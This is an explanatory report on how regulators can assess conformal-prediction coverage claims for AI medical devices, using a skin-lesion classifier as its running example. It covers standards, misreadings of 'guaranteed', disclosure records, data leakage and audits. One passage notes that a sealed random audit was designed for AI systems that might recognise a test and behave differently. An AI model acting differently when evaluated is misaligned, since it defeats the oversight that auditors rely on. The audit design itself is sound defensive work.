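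The exception in the AI Act also leaves other laws unchanged. For the skin-lesion device, a new threshold may still need the notified body's approval under the medical device rules. If the device is exempt from the AI Act because the maker launched it before August 2028, the maker may hesitate to recalibrate for fear that an authority will call the update a significant change of design. A new threshold is hard to call a redesign when the model and purpose stay the same. The Commission could usefully confirm this in its guidelines, because otherwise the exemption gives makers a reason to leave an outdated threshold in place.

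### The state of the standards

When the law is this general, companies normally rely on harmonised standards for the details. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it doesn't. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced a 2023 request.

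One harmonised standard was ready by October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced EN 18286, on quality management systems, as the first standard to support the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after it was cited in the Official Journal. It covers how a company organises its work, including testing and record-keeping. A provider that follows it may have an excellent procedure for calibrating its devices, but following the standard creates no presumption that any particular device is accurate enough.

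A standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is further behind. The draft went to national members for comment in May 2026.

Work on the accuracy standard, which matters most for a coverage claim, has had to start again. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), the Serbian edition of a draft European standard, covered accuracy and robustness together, and its comment period closed on 6 January 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in an EU-funded catalogue of standards, now lists transparency as the subject of part 2. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Germany's standards body DIN, keeps the old title but describes a transparency standard, with a draft expected in January 2027. According to DIN, accuracy is now a separate fourth part, on which work began on 4 August 2026.

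StandICT.eu gives the scope of this fourth part as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for accuracy in all sectors, with no reference to statistical confidence, sample sizes or prediction sets. The full standard may cover them, but it is unlikely to set an error limit for either marking exams or detecting melanoma, because it has to suit both. It is also unfinished, so an applicant cannot yet show that 90% coverage "complies with the European accuracy standard".

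### Standards on uncertainty

Applicants may cite two other documents that deal directly with uncertainty in AI. DIN's *Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), also known as DIN SPEC 92005, explains where uncertainty comes from, describes methods for estimating it, and sets out requirements and recommendations on topics including statistical confidence, calibration, overconfidence and how understandable the results are to people. The document divides methods into those that work with any model, as conformal prediction does, and those designed for particular models. One of its two worked examples is a drone landing, and the other applies an uncertainty wrapper, the Fraunhofer technique described in the previous section, to traffic-sign recognition.

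A DIN SPEC is a document that a group of interested organisations can write quickly, without the broad consensus that a full German standard requires. It has no special status under the AI Act, and following it creates no presumption of conformity.

The international version is ISO/IEC TS 25223, which is still a draft. ISO publishes a technical specification (TS) when a subject is still developing or agreement on a full standard cannot be reached. *Guidance and requirements for uncertainty quantification in AI systems*, the British standards body BSI's call for comments on the proposal, describes guidance and requirements for every stage of an AI system's life. According to the notice, existing AI standards do not treat uncertainty in detail. The proposed clauses follow the same order as DIN SPEC 92005, from terminology through applications and methods to requirements, so the German text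 is probably the best available guide to what the international one will contain. Even the finished version would not create a presumption of conformity, because only a European standard cited in the Official Journal can do that.

A third draft, ISO's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3), covers how to select, apply and manage statistical methods for assessing robustness. It could become a reference point for methods like RoMA, but a provider should not cite it to support a coverage claim.

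All three documents can still be useful in a file. If a provider has not applied harmonised standards, Annex IV requires it to describe in detail how it meets the Act's requirements and to list the other standards and specifications it used. A provider could list DIN SPEC 92005 there and show how it met each relevant recommendation. The reviewer should then examine the evidence for each claim, such as the sample size and the test on new patients, because a list of specifications has no legal weight by itself.

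## Anticipating how non-experts will read the guarantee

Most people who see a coverage figure will find it in the instructions for use, a public summary or a brochure, without the formula behind it. A doctor, a hospital buyer and a patient can then understand the same words differently. After working out what the maker may claim, a reviewer also has to consider what these readers will believe.

### The likely misreadings

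For the skin-lesion device, "90% coverage guaranteed" invites at least eight mistakes.

| What a reader may conclude | What is true |
|---|---|
| This patient's list has a 90% chance of being right. | The 90% is an average over patients, and the chance for any one of them may be much higher or lower. |
| The lists are right for 90% of every group. | The device could miss every diagnosis in a group that makes up a tenth of patients and still average 90%. |
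| The lists are right 90% of the time at any hospital. | The figure applies only where patients and cameras resemble those behind the calibration set. |
| If the list has one diagnosis, that diagnosis is 90% certain. | Lists with one diagnosis can be wrong more or less often than longer ones, so the maker has to measure their error rate separately. |
| The device has ruled out any diagnosis that is not on the list. | The list may omit the right diagnosis for one patient in ten, and that diagnosis may be melanoma. |
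| The diagnoses on the list are equally likely. | A diagnosis enters the list if it passes the threshold, whether it passes narrowly or easily. |
| "Distribution-free" means free of assumptions. | The data can have any shape, but future patients must be exchangeable with the calibration patients. |
| "Guaranteed" means safe. | The guarantee limits how often the list omits the right diagnosis, not how much harm an omission does. |

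The 90% figure does not apply to each patient, although assuming that it does is probably the most tempting of these misreadings. The device sometimes shows an empty list, which is certain to be wrong. It may also list all seven diagnoses, which is certain to be right if those are the only possibilities.

### Specialists make the same mistakes

As noted earlier, Octadion and colleagues claim that their 90% coverage applies to every patient. They make this claim directly after calling their method a practical heuristic. In their own test on colon tissue, coverage was 88.1% for lists in one range of lengths. A shortfall that small could be due to chance, but even a group average of exactly 90% would not establish the coverage for each patient in the group.

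Bellotti and Zhao also treat coverage as a probability for an individual patient. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites applied papers that describe conformal results as "personalized" or "individualized".

Other wording is misleading without being false. A lung-cancer study, *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, argues that a clinical model must convey how much confidence its prediction deserves for the individual patient, then presents conformal prediction as the solution. Many readers will conclude that the coverage figure applies to the individual patient. The study is more careful about ambiguous prediction sets, which it advises doctors to read as a sign that the biomarkers are inconclusive and a reason to monitor the patient more closely, but not to change treatment.

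### What surveys about confidence intervals suggest

The closest large body of evidence on how readers interpret such guarantees is about the 95% confidence interval, a range that researchers report around an estimate such as an average. Across repeated samples, 95% of the ranges calculated this way contain the true value. Like marginal coverage, the percentage describes the method over many uses, but readers tend to apply it to the single result they are reading.

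In 2014, Rink Hoekstra and colleagues surveyed 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 118 researchers. They described an experiment with a 95% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4 and asked whether six statements followed from it. One was that the true average has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Hoekstra's team considered all six false, but on average the first-year students accepted 3.51 of them, the master's students 3.24 and the researchers 3.45. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of such studies by Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), reports that only about 2% of respondents rejected all six and that experience made no meaningful difference.

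The psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected that respondents may have been using "probability" in a legitimate everyday sense. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, replied that the problem remains whatever word is used. They replaced "probability" with a nonsense word, "bunky", and still reached a contradiction, because one case belongs to many groups with different long-run rates. A woman's risk of dying of cancer, for example, depends on whether one counts all women, people in her profession or people in her city.

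The coverage of a confidence interval also depends on which samples are counted. Suppose ten measurements produce an interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Over all possible samples, 95% of intervals computed this way contain the true average. But if the measurements in this sample vary 1.4 times as much as the population does, the interval is unusually wide, and 99.8% of intervals from samples that vary this much contain the true average. Similarly, a patient with a skin lesion belongs to the group of all patients, the group with the same skin type, and the group whose lists of possible diagnoses are the same length, and coverage may differ between these groups.

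García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, raised a different objection, that the survey counted guesses as misunderstandings because it offered only false statements and required an answer to each. They repeated it in Madrid with 313 first-year and 158 master's students, adding two statements that they considered correct. First-year students, who had not yet studied the subject, accepted the false and the added statements equally often, while master's students were more inclined to accept the added ones. The researchers then asked 144 of the master's students which answers they would rather have left out. Eighteen would have left out all eight, and only 15 would have kept every answer. Lytsy and colleagues note that statisticians dispute even the two added statements.

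Hoekstra's survey therefore probably overstates how many people hold firm false beliefs. That should not reassure regulators much, because a doctor who guesses what a percentage means can make the same mistake as one who feels sure.

Lytsy and colleagues found similar misreadings in a review of 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants. The errors appeared in every group, including clinicians and statisticians. In studies of medical residents and nursing teachers, only 12% to 46% answered questions about confidence intervals correctly. People's confidence in their answers was often a poor guide to whether they were right. But presentation made a difference. Among Australian students, 39% took a statistically nonsignificant result to mean "no effect" when they saw a significance test, compared with 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

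Prediction sets have an advantage over confidence intervals because people can check them against outcomes. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana compare a confidence interval to a raffle ticket for a draw that never takes place, since nobody learns the true value. When an AI system lists possible diagnoses for a skin lesion, a biopsy can show whether the list included the correct one. The system's maker can therefore tell readers how often past lists included the correct diagnosis instead of giving them an abstract probability.

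### Experiments with prediction sets

Two randomised experiments tested whether prediction sets help people. For *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 people online to identify objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in online comments, or types of name in sentences. In each task, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw conformal lists that contained the right answer about as often. The conformal lists varied in length and averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels. The researchers told everyone who saw a list how often such lists contained the right answer.

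People with conformal lists were more accurate on all three tasks than people with three fixed answers. The effect sizes were 0.5 for photographs, 0.4 for emotions and 0.7 for names, where 1 means the group averages differ by one standard deviation of individual scores. Compared with people who had no help, the effect sizes were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.0. The lists did not consistently save time, and on the emotion and name tasks the model's first choice alone was more accurate than people with lists.

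Participants chose an answer from the conformal list 92% to 99% of the time, close to the coverage figure they had seen. They may have understood the figure, but they could also have learned how far to trust the lists by seeing the right answer after every response, feedback that doctors rarely get so quickly.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) gave 600 people a harder task, with 1,000 possible labels. Each person labelled 16 photographs. The researchers had added heavy blur, snow or frost to 12 of these, which made them unlike the model's training images. A quarter of the participants had no help. Each of the others saw either the model's first choice with its confidence score, its top ten choices with their scores, or a conformal list with a 95% coverage target.

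| Photographs | No help | First choice | Top ten | Conformal list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53% | 74% | 76% | 73% |
| Distorted | 38% | 59% | 59% | 63% |
| Distorted and hard, lists averaging 30 labels | 24% | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Distorted and hard, lists averaging 91 labels | 52% | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The percentages are the share of correct labels, and those in the last two rows are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. Conformal lists had the clearest advantage on hard, distorted photographs, where the other displays sometimes made people less accurate than they were with no help. But the longest lists were no better than no help. On easy distorted photographs, people with conformal lists were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for people who saw only the first choice.

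The results for unfamiliar images also depend on which images the researchers selected. The lists contained the right label for 38 of the 40 distorted photographs in the experiment (95%). Across the full collection of 25,000 photographs, the same distortions reduced that share to between 72% and 91%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the guarantee no longer holds for a new hospital's patients.

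Participants given conformal lists also overvalued them. On average, they said they would pay $1.78 to use the lists again, although the lists had raised their expected earnings by only about $0.98. A maker's evidence that doctors like its lists therefore doesn't show how much the lists help them.

Neither experiment measured whether people understood coverage. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether users misread coverage the way they misread confidence intervals, or wrongly dismiss labels missing from the list.

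### Clinicians and assessors

In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), nine senior and seven junior clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics used a system that explained its predictions. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly, but their accuracy did not. This evidence is indirect because the system did not produce conformal lists, and a study of 16 people can easily miss a real improvement in accuracy. Still, a regulator should worry that the word "guaranteed" could also make doctors surer without making them right more often.

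*Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal prediction's lists of possible classes for images of cervical cells with the labels several experts had given each image. The lists reliably included the right class but often added unlikely ones. A doctor who assumes that every item on a list is a serious possibility could order unnecessary tests.

Hullman and colleagues also describe interviews in which clinicians explained how they would use prediction sets. One use was to rule out a critical condition that would make a treatment dangerous. This is safe only if the set rarely omits that condition when the patient has it, and overall coverage does not guarantee that.

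None of these studies reports results for regulators or conformity assessors, so they don't show whether assessors can distinguish a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets from one that applies to a particular device. They also don't show whether the word "guaranteed" makes assessors more likely to pass a weak file. A regulator could investigate both questions cheaply by giving its own reviewers two differently worded versions of the same file.

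### Whether users need to understand the theory

An applicant may reply that people can benefit from the lists without understanding the guarantee. The experiment by Cresswell and colleagues supports this, since its participants needed no specialist knowledge. A short list is a useful signal even to someone who has never heard of exchangeability. Requiring every doctor to pass a statistics exam would needlessly deprive patients of a helpful tool.

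But the benefit in these experiments was an average, on tasks where coverage held and a wrong answer harmed nobody. For a device that can miss a cancer, it matters how doctors use the list. Suppose a doctor working alone recognises 85 of 100 melanomas, and the device lists melanoma for 60 of them. If the doctor dismisses any diagnosis not on the list, they will recognise at most 60, but they could recognise more than 85 if they use the list only for extra suggestions.

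Hullman and colleagues add that theory does not determine how best to use a list, because the list alone does not show which of its items are more likely. The instructions should therefore explain how to use a list as well as what coverage means. The applicant's reply also does not cover assessors and hospital buyers, who never work with the lists and must decide from the written claim.

### Wordings to allow and refuse

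A reviewer can prevent many misreadings by insisting on plain counts and stated limits. The figures below are invented for the skin-lesion device.

| Refuse | Allow |
|---|---|
| "90% certain to include your patient's diagnosis" | "In a test on 500 new patients, the list included the right diagnosis for 450 and omitted it for 50." |
| "Equally reliable for every skin type" | "The list included the right diagnosis for 21 of 25 patients with the darkest skin types. This is too few patients for a precise estimate." |
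| "Proven for use in any clinic" | "We tested the device at the hospitals and with the cameras named below. We do not know how often its lists are right elsewhere." |
| "A single diagnosis is a confident result" | "When the list had one diagnosis, it was wrong for 30 of 300 patients." |
| "Melanoma ruled out" | "Melanoma is still possible when it is not on the list. The list omitted it for 4 of 50 patients who had it." |
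| "Distribution-free, so it makes no assumptions" | "The 90% figure assumes that future patients are like those we used to set the threshold." |
| "Guaranteed safe" | "The 90% figure describes how often the list includes the right diagnosis. It does not measure the harm from a missed one." |

For doctors and patients, a count of past cases is usually better than the word "guarantee". It specifies the group it describes, which avoids the problem that Morey and colleagues identified. The count for the 500 test patients also remains true if conditions change, whereas a 90% guarantee becomes false if a new camera lowers coverage to 70%. Readers may still expect the same result with the new camera, so the maker should print the test conditions beside the count.

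The count has to come from patients whose data were not used to build or calibrate the device, because a count from the calibration patients would look like a test result without being one. If the maker has not tested the device on new patients, it should say so instead of using the word "guaranteed".

The word "guarantee" can stay in the technical file, next to the formula and its assumptions. Replacing it everywhere with a softer word would achieve little. Some statisticians want to rename confidence intervals "compatibility intervals", but the "bunky" argument suggests that people would still apply a long-run rate to a single case whatever the name.

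### Testing what users understand

None of the experiments above compared a count with a guarantee, so the advice to prefer counts is a judgement that the maker should test. The reviewer should ask for a comprehension test of the final screens and instructions with the doctors who will use the device. Kladny and colleagues call for standards on communicating these guarantees, and until such standards exist, a comprehension test is the best available check.

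The disputes over Hoekstra's survey suggest that the maker should mix true and false statements in its own survey and allow "I don't know" as an answer. It should also ask doctors what they would do, since a doctor can recite a definition and still misuse a list. One question might describe a fast-growing lesion for which the device lists only "mole". A doctor who would send this patient home because melanoma is not on the list has dangerously misunderstood the device.

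The maker should count dangerous answers separately from harmless ones, because a good average score could hide them. If none of 30 doctors gives a dangerous answer, the maker can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of similar doctors would. To lower that limit to 5%, the maker would need 59 doctors, none of whom gives a dangerous answer. The maker could also randomly assign doctors to two wordings of the guarantee and keep the one that produces fewer mistakes.

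If too many doctors misread the claim, the maker should change the wording or the screen and repeat the test with different doctors, because the first group may have learned from the questions. A maker that also sells the device directly to patients needs to test patients separately and ask them when they would see a doctor.

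## Deciding what to require the applicant to disclose

Doctors who fully understand a claim can still be misled if it is false. To judge whether it is true, a reviewer needs basic facts about how the maker produced the number. A record of twelve items would cover most of these facts in two or three pages.

### The disclosure record

Each item below is included because it can expose a specific failure. The entries for the skin-lesion device are invented.

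| Item | Entry for the skin-lesion device | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim and formula | "We are 95% confident that this device covers at least 87.7% of patients." P(coverage of this device ≥ 0.877) ≥ 0.95 | An average over calibration sets presented as a promise about one device |
| 2. α, δ and rank of the threshold | α = 0.1, δ = 0.05, 451st of 500 scores | A threshold set too low |
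| 3. Unit of sampling | One patient, with one photograph each | Repeated photographs or video frames counted as separate evidence |
| 4. Number of independent units | Calibration: 500. Main test: 500. Extra melanoma test: 150 | A percentage based on too few people |
| 5. Sites, dates and equipment | Calibration: hospitals A, B and C, 2025. Main test: hospitals D and E, January to June 2026. Extra melanoma test: stored photographs from hospital E, 2021 to 2025. Camera types 1 and 2 throughout | Data unlike those the device will meet in use |
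| 6. Selection and labelling | Calibration and main test: consecutive patients. Extra melanoma test: all stored cases with a confirmed melanoma. Pathology for lesions that doctors removed, and three dermatologists for the rest, who disagreed on 6% | Hand-picked easy cases, or doubtful diagnoses treated as certain |
| 7. Separation from training and testing | Training: a public archive of photographs from 2018 to 2023, with hospital E among the contributors. No patient in the calibration set or main test is in the archive, and none is in both sets. Extra melanoma test: not checked | Patients whose photographs the model has already seen |
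| 8. Earlier uses of the calibration set | None. The maker chose the model and the 90% target first | Tuning on the calibration patients |
| 9. Coverage and list length | Reported overall, by named group and by outside hospital (next table) | Long lists, or a weak group hidden by the average |
| 10. Known departures from exchangeability | No patients from family practices or cancer clinics | A claim extended to places without evidence |
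| 11. Conditions that void the claim | Any other camera type, a new model, or a change in how the camera processes photographs | Use of the claim after its basis has gone |
| 12. Recalibration | By 30 June 2027, or sooner if the monthly monitoring raises an alarm | A threshold that nobody revisits |

Item 2 includes the rank because an assessor can check "451st of 500" in a minute, though some applicants will think it is too much detail. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who studied a device much like this one, describe their threshold in prose as a quantile "with some finite correction", which an assessor can't check.

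Item 7 needs particular care if the maker calibrates twice, first to correct the model's probabilities and then to set the conformal threshold. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinson's disease and similar conditions, set aside separate patient records for the second step. Using the same patients for both steps carries the same risk as choosing a model on the calibration set, so the disclosure record should have a line for each step.

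Item 8 is the hardest to verify, because often only the maker knows how many models it tried. A signed and dated statement at least gives the regulator grounds for enforcement if development logs later show it was false. A test on new patients also limits the harm from a false statement, because an exact binomial bound from that test is valid whatever the maker did with the calibration set.

### Deciding from the record

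Suppose the regulator and the maker agreed on three conditions before the test. With 95% confidence, the lists must omit the right diagnosis for at most 15% of all patients, and must omit melanoma for at most 10% of those who have it. The lists must also average no more than two diagnoses. The maker reports these invented results:

| Test patients | Right diagnosis on the list | Average list length | Upper limit on the miss rate, with 95% confidence |
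|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the main test | 450 of 500 | 1.8 | 12.5% |
| Hospital D | 229 of 250 | 1.7 | 11.9% |
| Hospital E | 221 of 250 | 1.9 | 15.5% |
| Patients with the darkest skin types | 21 of 25 | 2.6 | 33% |
| Patients given one diagnosis | 270 of 300 | 1.0 | 13.3% |
| Melanoma patients, both tests | 190 of 200 | 2.2 | 8.3% |

The device appears to meet all three conditions. Hospital E's upper limit is slightly above 15%, but the condition applies to the two hospitals combined, and chance could easily explain the difference between them. The reviewer might ask for more of the monthly monitoring at hospital E. The device could be missing a third of diagnoses in patients with the darkest skin types, so the instructions should warn doctors that the evidence for these patients is weak. With those additions, the reviewer would be inclined to approve the device for clinics like the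 ones in the test.

Items 5 and 7 contain a defect that changes this decision. The model was trained on a public archive that includes photographs from hospital E up to 2023, and the extra melanoma photographs came from the same hospital, starting in 2021. The reviewer notices the three-year overlap and asks the maker to compare patient numbers. The maker finds that 80 of the 150 extra melanoma patients were in the training archive, and that the device listed melanoma for all 80.

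Without those 80, the device missed 10 of 120 melanomas, and the upper limit on its miss rate rises from 8.3% to 13.7%. That is above the agreed 10%, so the reviewer can't approve the device on this evidence.

If the true miss rate is 8.3%, the maker would need to test about 1,900 new melanoma patients for an 80% chance of showing that it is below 10%, which would be expensive. The maker would do better to set a separate, more cautious threshold for melanoma and test the changed device on 100 new melanoma patients. To pass, the device could miss at most four of them. The reviewer would then have to recheck the length of the lists, because the new threshold would add melanoma to more of them.

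Some researchers already publish the facts needed for this kind of check. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) describes models trained on 330 people who enrolled in 2004–2005 and tested on 411 who enrolled between 2010 and 2021. The researchers compared participant ID numbers and found no overlap. They also report that 50.6% of the first group and 17.8% of the second went on to develop Alzheimer's disease.

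The same study shows why a record should contain numbers and not just the applicant's interpretation of them. It reports a calibration slope of 2.06 in the later group, which it interprets as overconfidence. By the usual definition, a slope above 1 means the opposite, that the predicted probabilities are too close to the average. Readers can notice the discrepancy only because the paper gives the figure.

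### Which items each audience needs

The regulator's file should contain all twelve items, the 500 calibration scores, and the results of the patient-number comparison. Much of this belongs in the technical documentation that the FDA and the EU already expect.

**The public summary** should give the claim with α and δ, the number of patients, the types of hospital, the dates and the cameras. It should also give the test results by group, the known departures from exchangeability, the voiding conditions and the expiry date. The FDA's draft guidance recommends that the summary explain how the maker kept test data independent of training data, so it should also include a short version of item 7. The most likely readers are hospital buyers and outside researchers.

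The instructions for the user should be much shorter. A doctor needs the test counts, the cameras and clinics they apply to, the groups with weak evidence, the changes that void the claim, and the date it expires. The rank of the threshold would distract from these.

### What existing reporting instruments leave out

Applicants may already have a model card, a datasheet or a completed reporting checklist. These are useful, but none has a dedicated place for the data used to set a conformal threshold.

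A model card is a short summary of what a model is for and how well it performs. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and the FDA's draft includes an example for medical devices, though the agency does not require one. The example has separate sections for development data and test data, so a maker could describe its training photographs in one and its test patients in the other without mentioning the 500 calibration patients. Under the draft, the confidential submission should also describe how the maker split the development data, including "any additional subsets", and what it used each part for. The regulator would therefore learn about the calibration set from a complete submission, but a hospital that reads only the model card might not.

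Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, are questionnaires about how and why a dataset was collected. They include a question about whether anyone has already used the data for another task, which could reveal a reused calibration set. But they cover only the dataset, so they don't record which score became the threshold or what coverage resulted.

The most detailed of the three is *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a 27-item checklist for scientific papers about models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome. Researchers who follow it report the sources and dates of the data, the number and location of centres, how they divided the data and chose any thresholds, and performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups. A careful author could describe a conformal calibration set under these items, but none of them calls for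 it.

Because "calibration" has two meanings, applicants are more likely to leave the calibration set out of their disclosures. Collins and colleagues use the word only in the forecaster's sense, so an applicant can meet the checklist's request for "calibration" with just a plot of predicted against observed risk. The calibration annex in DIN SPEC 92005 also deals with measuring and correcting uncertainty estimates.

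| Question about the calibration set | FDA's example model card | Datasheet | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did it come from? | Sources of development data, with no separate line for calibration | Yes | Yes, if the author counts it as development data |
| How many independent patients set the threshold? | No | Size of the dataset | Only if the author lists this step as a separate analysis |
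| Had anyone used it before? | No | Yes | Partly, through questions about tuning and data splits |
| How long are the prediction sets? | No | No | No |
| When does the guarantee expire? | No, though it covers updates and monitoring | No | No |

Regulators could fix this by adding a one-page section on calibration data to whichever document the applicant already uses. Collins and colleagues warn that their checklist is not a tool for judging quality, and the same would be true of this page, since a maker could complete it honestly and still have a poor device.

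### Objections to disclosure

A reviewer can recompute the threshold from 500 numbers between 0 and 1, and the binomial bounds from counts of patients and misses, without seeing names or photographs. The privacy risk increases when the maker adds details to each score, because a hospital may have had only one patient with a particular combination of diagnosis, skin type and month of visit. The public summary can merge groups of fewer than ten people, but the regulator should see the separate counts, since the smallest groups may have the worst coverage.

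**Trade secrets.** In its draft, the FDA asks makers for a confidential description of the model detailed enough for a competent specialist to build an equivalent one, and tells them to leave trade secrets out of the public summary. The record reveals much less than that description, because the number of calibration patients and the rank of the threshold would not help a competitor copy the model. A maker with a fair reason to keep the names of its partner hospitals private can give them to the regulator and publish only the type and region of each hospital.

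**Cost to small firms.** HHS, the US health department, estimated that a proposal to relax its rules on health record software would save developers more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, or up to 4,000 hours each on average. That estimate covers the whole proposed package, so it does not show how much time AI disclosure takes. For a coverage claim, the paperwork should be a small part of the expense, since the maker already needed most of the facts to compute the threshold. Testing on new patients costs far more, but a small firm can't skip it, because a missed melanoma is just as harmful whatever the size of the maker. A regulator can help by supplying a template and a spreadsheet that calculates the bounds.

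Publishing the calibration photographs would let anyone check the threshold, but the next version of the model might then train on them, even if only by accident because they were in a public archive. If it did, the maker could no longer use them to set a valid threshold for that version. The maker should publish the counts and keep the photographs private. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the score file, a short code computed from the file's contents that will no longer match if anyone later changes a score.

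**The objection that nobody reads disclosures** recently succeeded in the United States. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers predictive tools has had to give its users 31 facts about each tool, including its training data, validation and known limits, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). In October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised a rule that eliminates these "model cards", according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect at the end of December, with some provisions following on 1 January 2027.

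The objection is a good reason to keep the instructions short, since few doctors will study 31 facts between patients. It is a weaker argument against the regulator's file, because the regulator pays someone to read it. In the worked example, one reviewer stopped a flawed approval by comparing two sets of dates. A public summary can also be useful with very few readers if one of them is a statistician who advises hospitals on purchases.

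The evidence that disclosure helps users is incomplete. The FDA's draft cites research in which model cards increased trust and understanding, and says that suitable information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. But more trust is an improvement only if the device is reliable enough to justify it. A better test of disclosure would be whether doctors who have read the instructions stop relying on the lists when their clinic buys a camera that the instructions don't list. The draft also warns that telling users about a serious clinical risk may not be enough to control it, so a maker with a weak result for melanoma should do more than disclose it.

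### Independent recalculation

Recomputing the threshold from the score file catches mistakes in rounding or rank. Running the device on the calibration photographs takes more work, but it confirms that the scores came from the version on sale. To make this check possible, the maker should also file a fingerprint of the software. deVadoss proposes one for every certified system and would count any change to the system as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act. That definition is stricter than the law, which allows for changes planned in advance, and it would defeat the purpose of an agreed recalibration procedure.

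Neither check shows how often the lists are right for new patients. Measuring that requires cases the maker has never seen, which a third party could collect and keep private. The US standards institute NIST tests face recognition this way, running developers' software on images it does not release. For skin lesions, a university or a public health agency could hold the photographs and diagnoses. Small firms would not have to recruit their own patients, developers could not train models on the photographs, and a reviewer could compare the lengths of different devices' lists on the same people.

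Like any pass mark, a private collection becomes less reliable if makers can keep trying. The holder can keep the total chance of a wrong pass at 5% by fixing the number of attempts in advance, dividing the 5% among them, and reporting only "pass" or "fail", since a maker could use exact coverage figures to adjust its next version to suit these patients. The holder also has to add new patients as cameras and clinics change. Otherwise, it will pass devices based on photographs that no longer resemble those in use.

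The other option is to test the device on patients in ordinary clinics. deVadoss describes how to prevent either side from interfering with the sample:

1. **Choose.** Before the first patient arrives, the auditor picks at random which of the coming patients will be in the audit.
2. **Seal.** The auditor publishes a coded version of this selection, which keeps it secret but would expose any later change.
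3. **Use.** The device runs as usual on everyone, and nobody at the clinic knows which patients are in the audit.
4. **Reveal.** Independent experts establish the diagnoses of the selected patients, and the auditor then discloses the original selection.

deVadoss designed this for systems that might recognise a test and behave differently. The skin-lesion device is unlikely to do that, but clinic staff might take sharper photographs of patients they know are in an audit. The seal also stops the auditor from choosing patients after seeing the results. But it offers no protection if the maker controls the experts who decide the true diagnoses. deVadoss acknowledges that their independence has to come from the institution that runs the audit, since no statistical method can supply it.

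### An expiry date

Under item 12, the guarantee expires on a stated date unless the maker renews it, or sooner if monitoring raises an alarm or someone changes the system. deVadoss compares this with American airworthiness certificates, which stay valid only while the owner maintains the aircraft as the rules require. deVadoss argues that if regulation required such a record, running the system after the guarantee expired could count as negligence in an American court without further argument about what was reasonable.

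Certificates from notified bodies under the AI Act already expire after at most five years. Phone makers can change how their cameras process photographs several times in that period, so a coverage claim for the skin-lesion device should expire sooner. The regulator can't calculate the right date mathematically, because exchangeability can fail in the first week or hold for a decade. One year is a reasonable starting point for a device that depends on consumer cameras, and the regulator can extend it if several renewals show no change.

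An expiry date is still worthwhile when the maker monitors the device, because the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that coverage has held. To renew, the maker must show that the miss rate is acceptable. This need not take much extra work, since the monitoring plan already provides full diagnoses for 100 randomly chosen patients a month. The maker could use the latest 500 of these patients. If the device missed at most 61 of them, the maker could show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 15%. A device with true coverage of 90% would pass about 95% of the time.

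Yearly renewals give a bad device repeated chances to pass. Halving the permitted error at each round would turn away most acceptable devices. deVadoss also simulated α-investing, which gives the maker a budget of permitted error that shrinks after a failed test and grows after a pass. It certified 92% of acceptable systems over 24 rounds, and about 3% of all passes went to systems that should have failed. At least one such system passed in 34% of the simulations, so this method suits a regulator who can tolerate an occasional wrong renewal. For a device that can miss a cancer, the regulator could apply α-investing to overall coverage and keep a stricter, separate test for melanoma.
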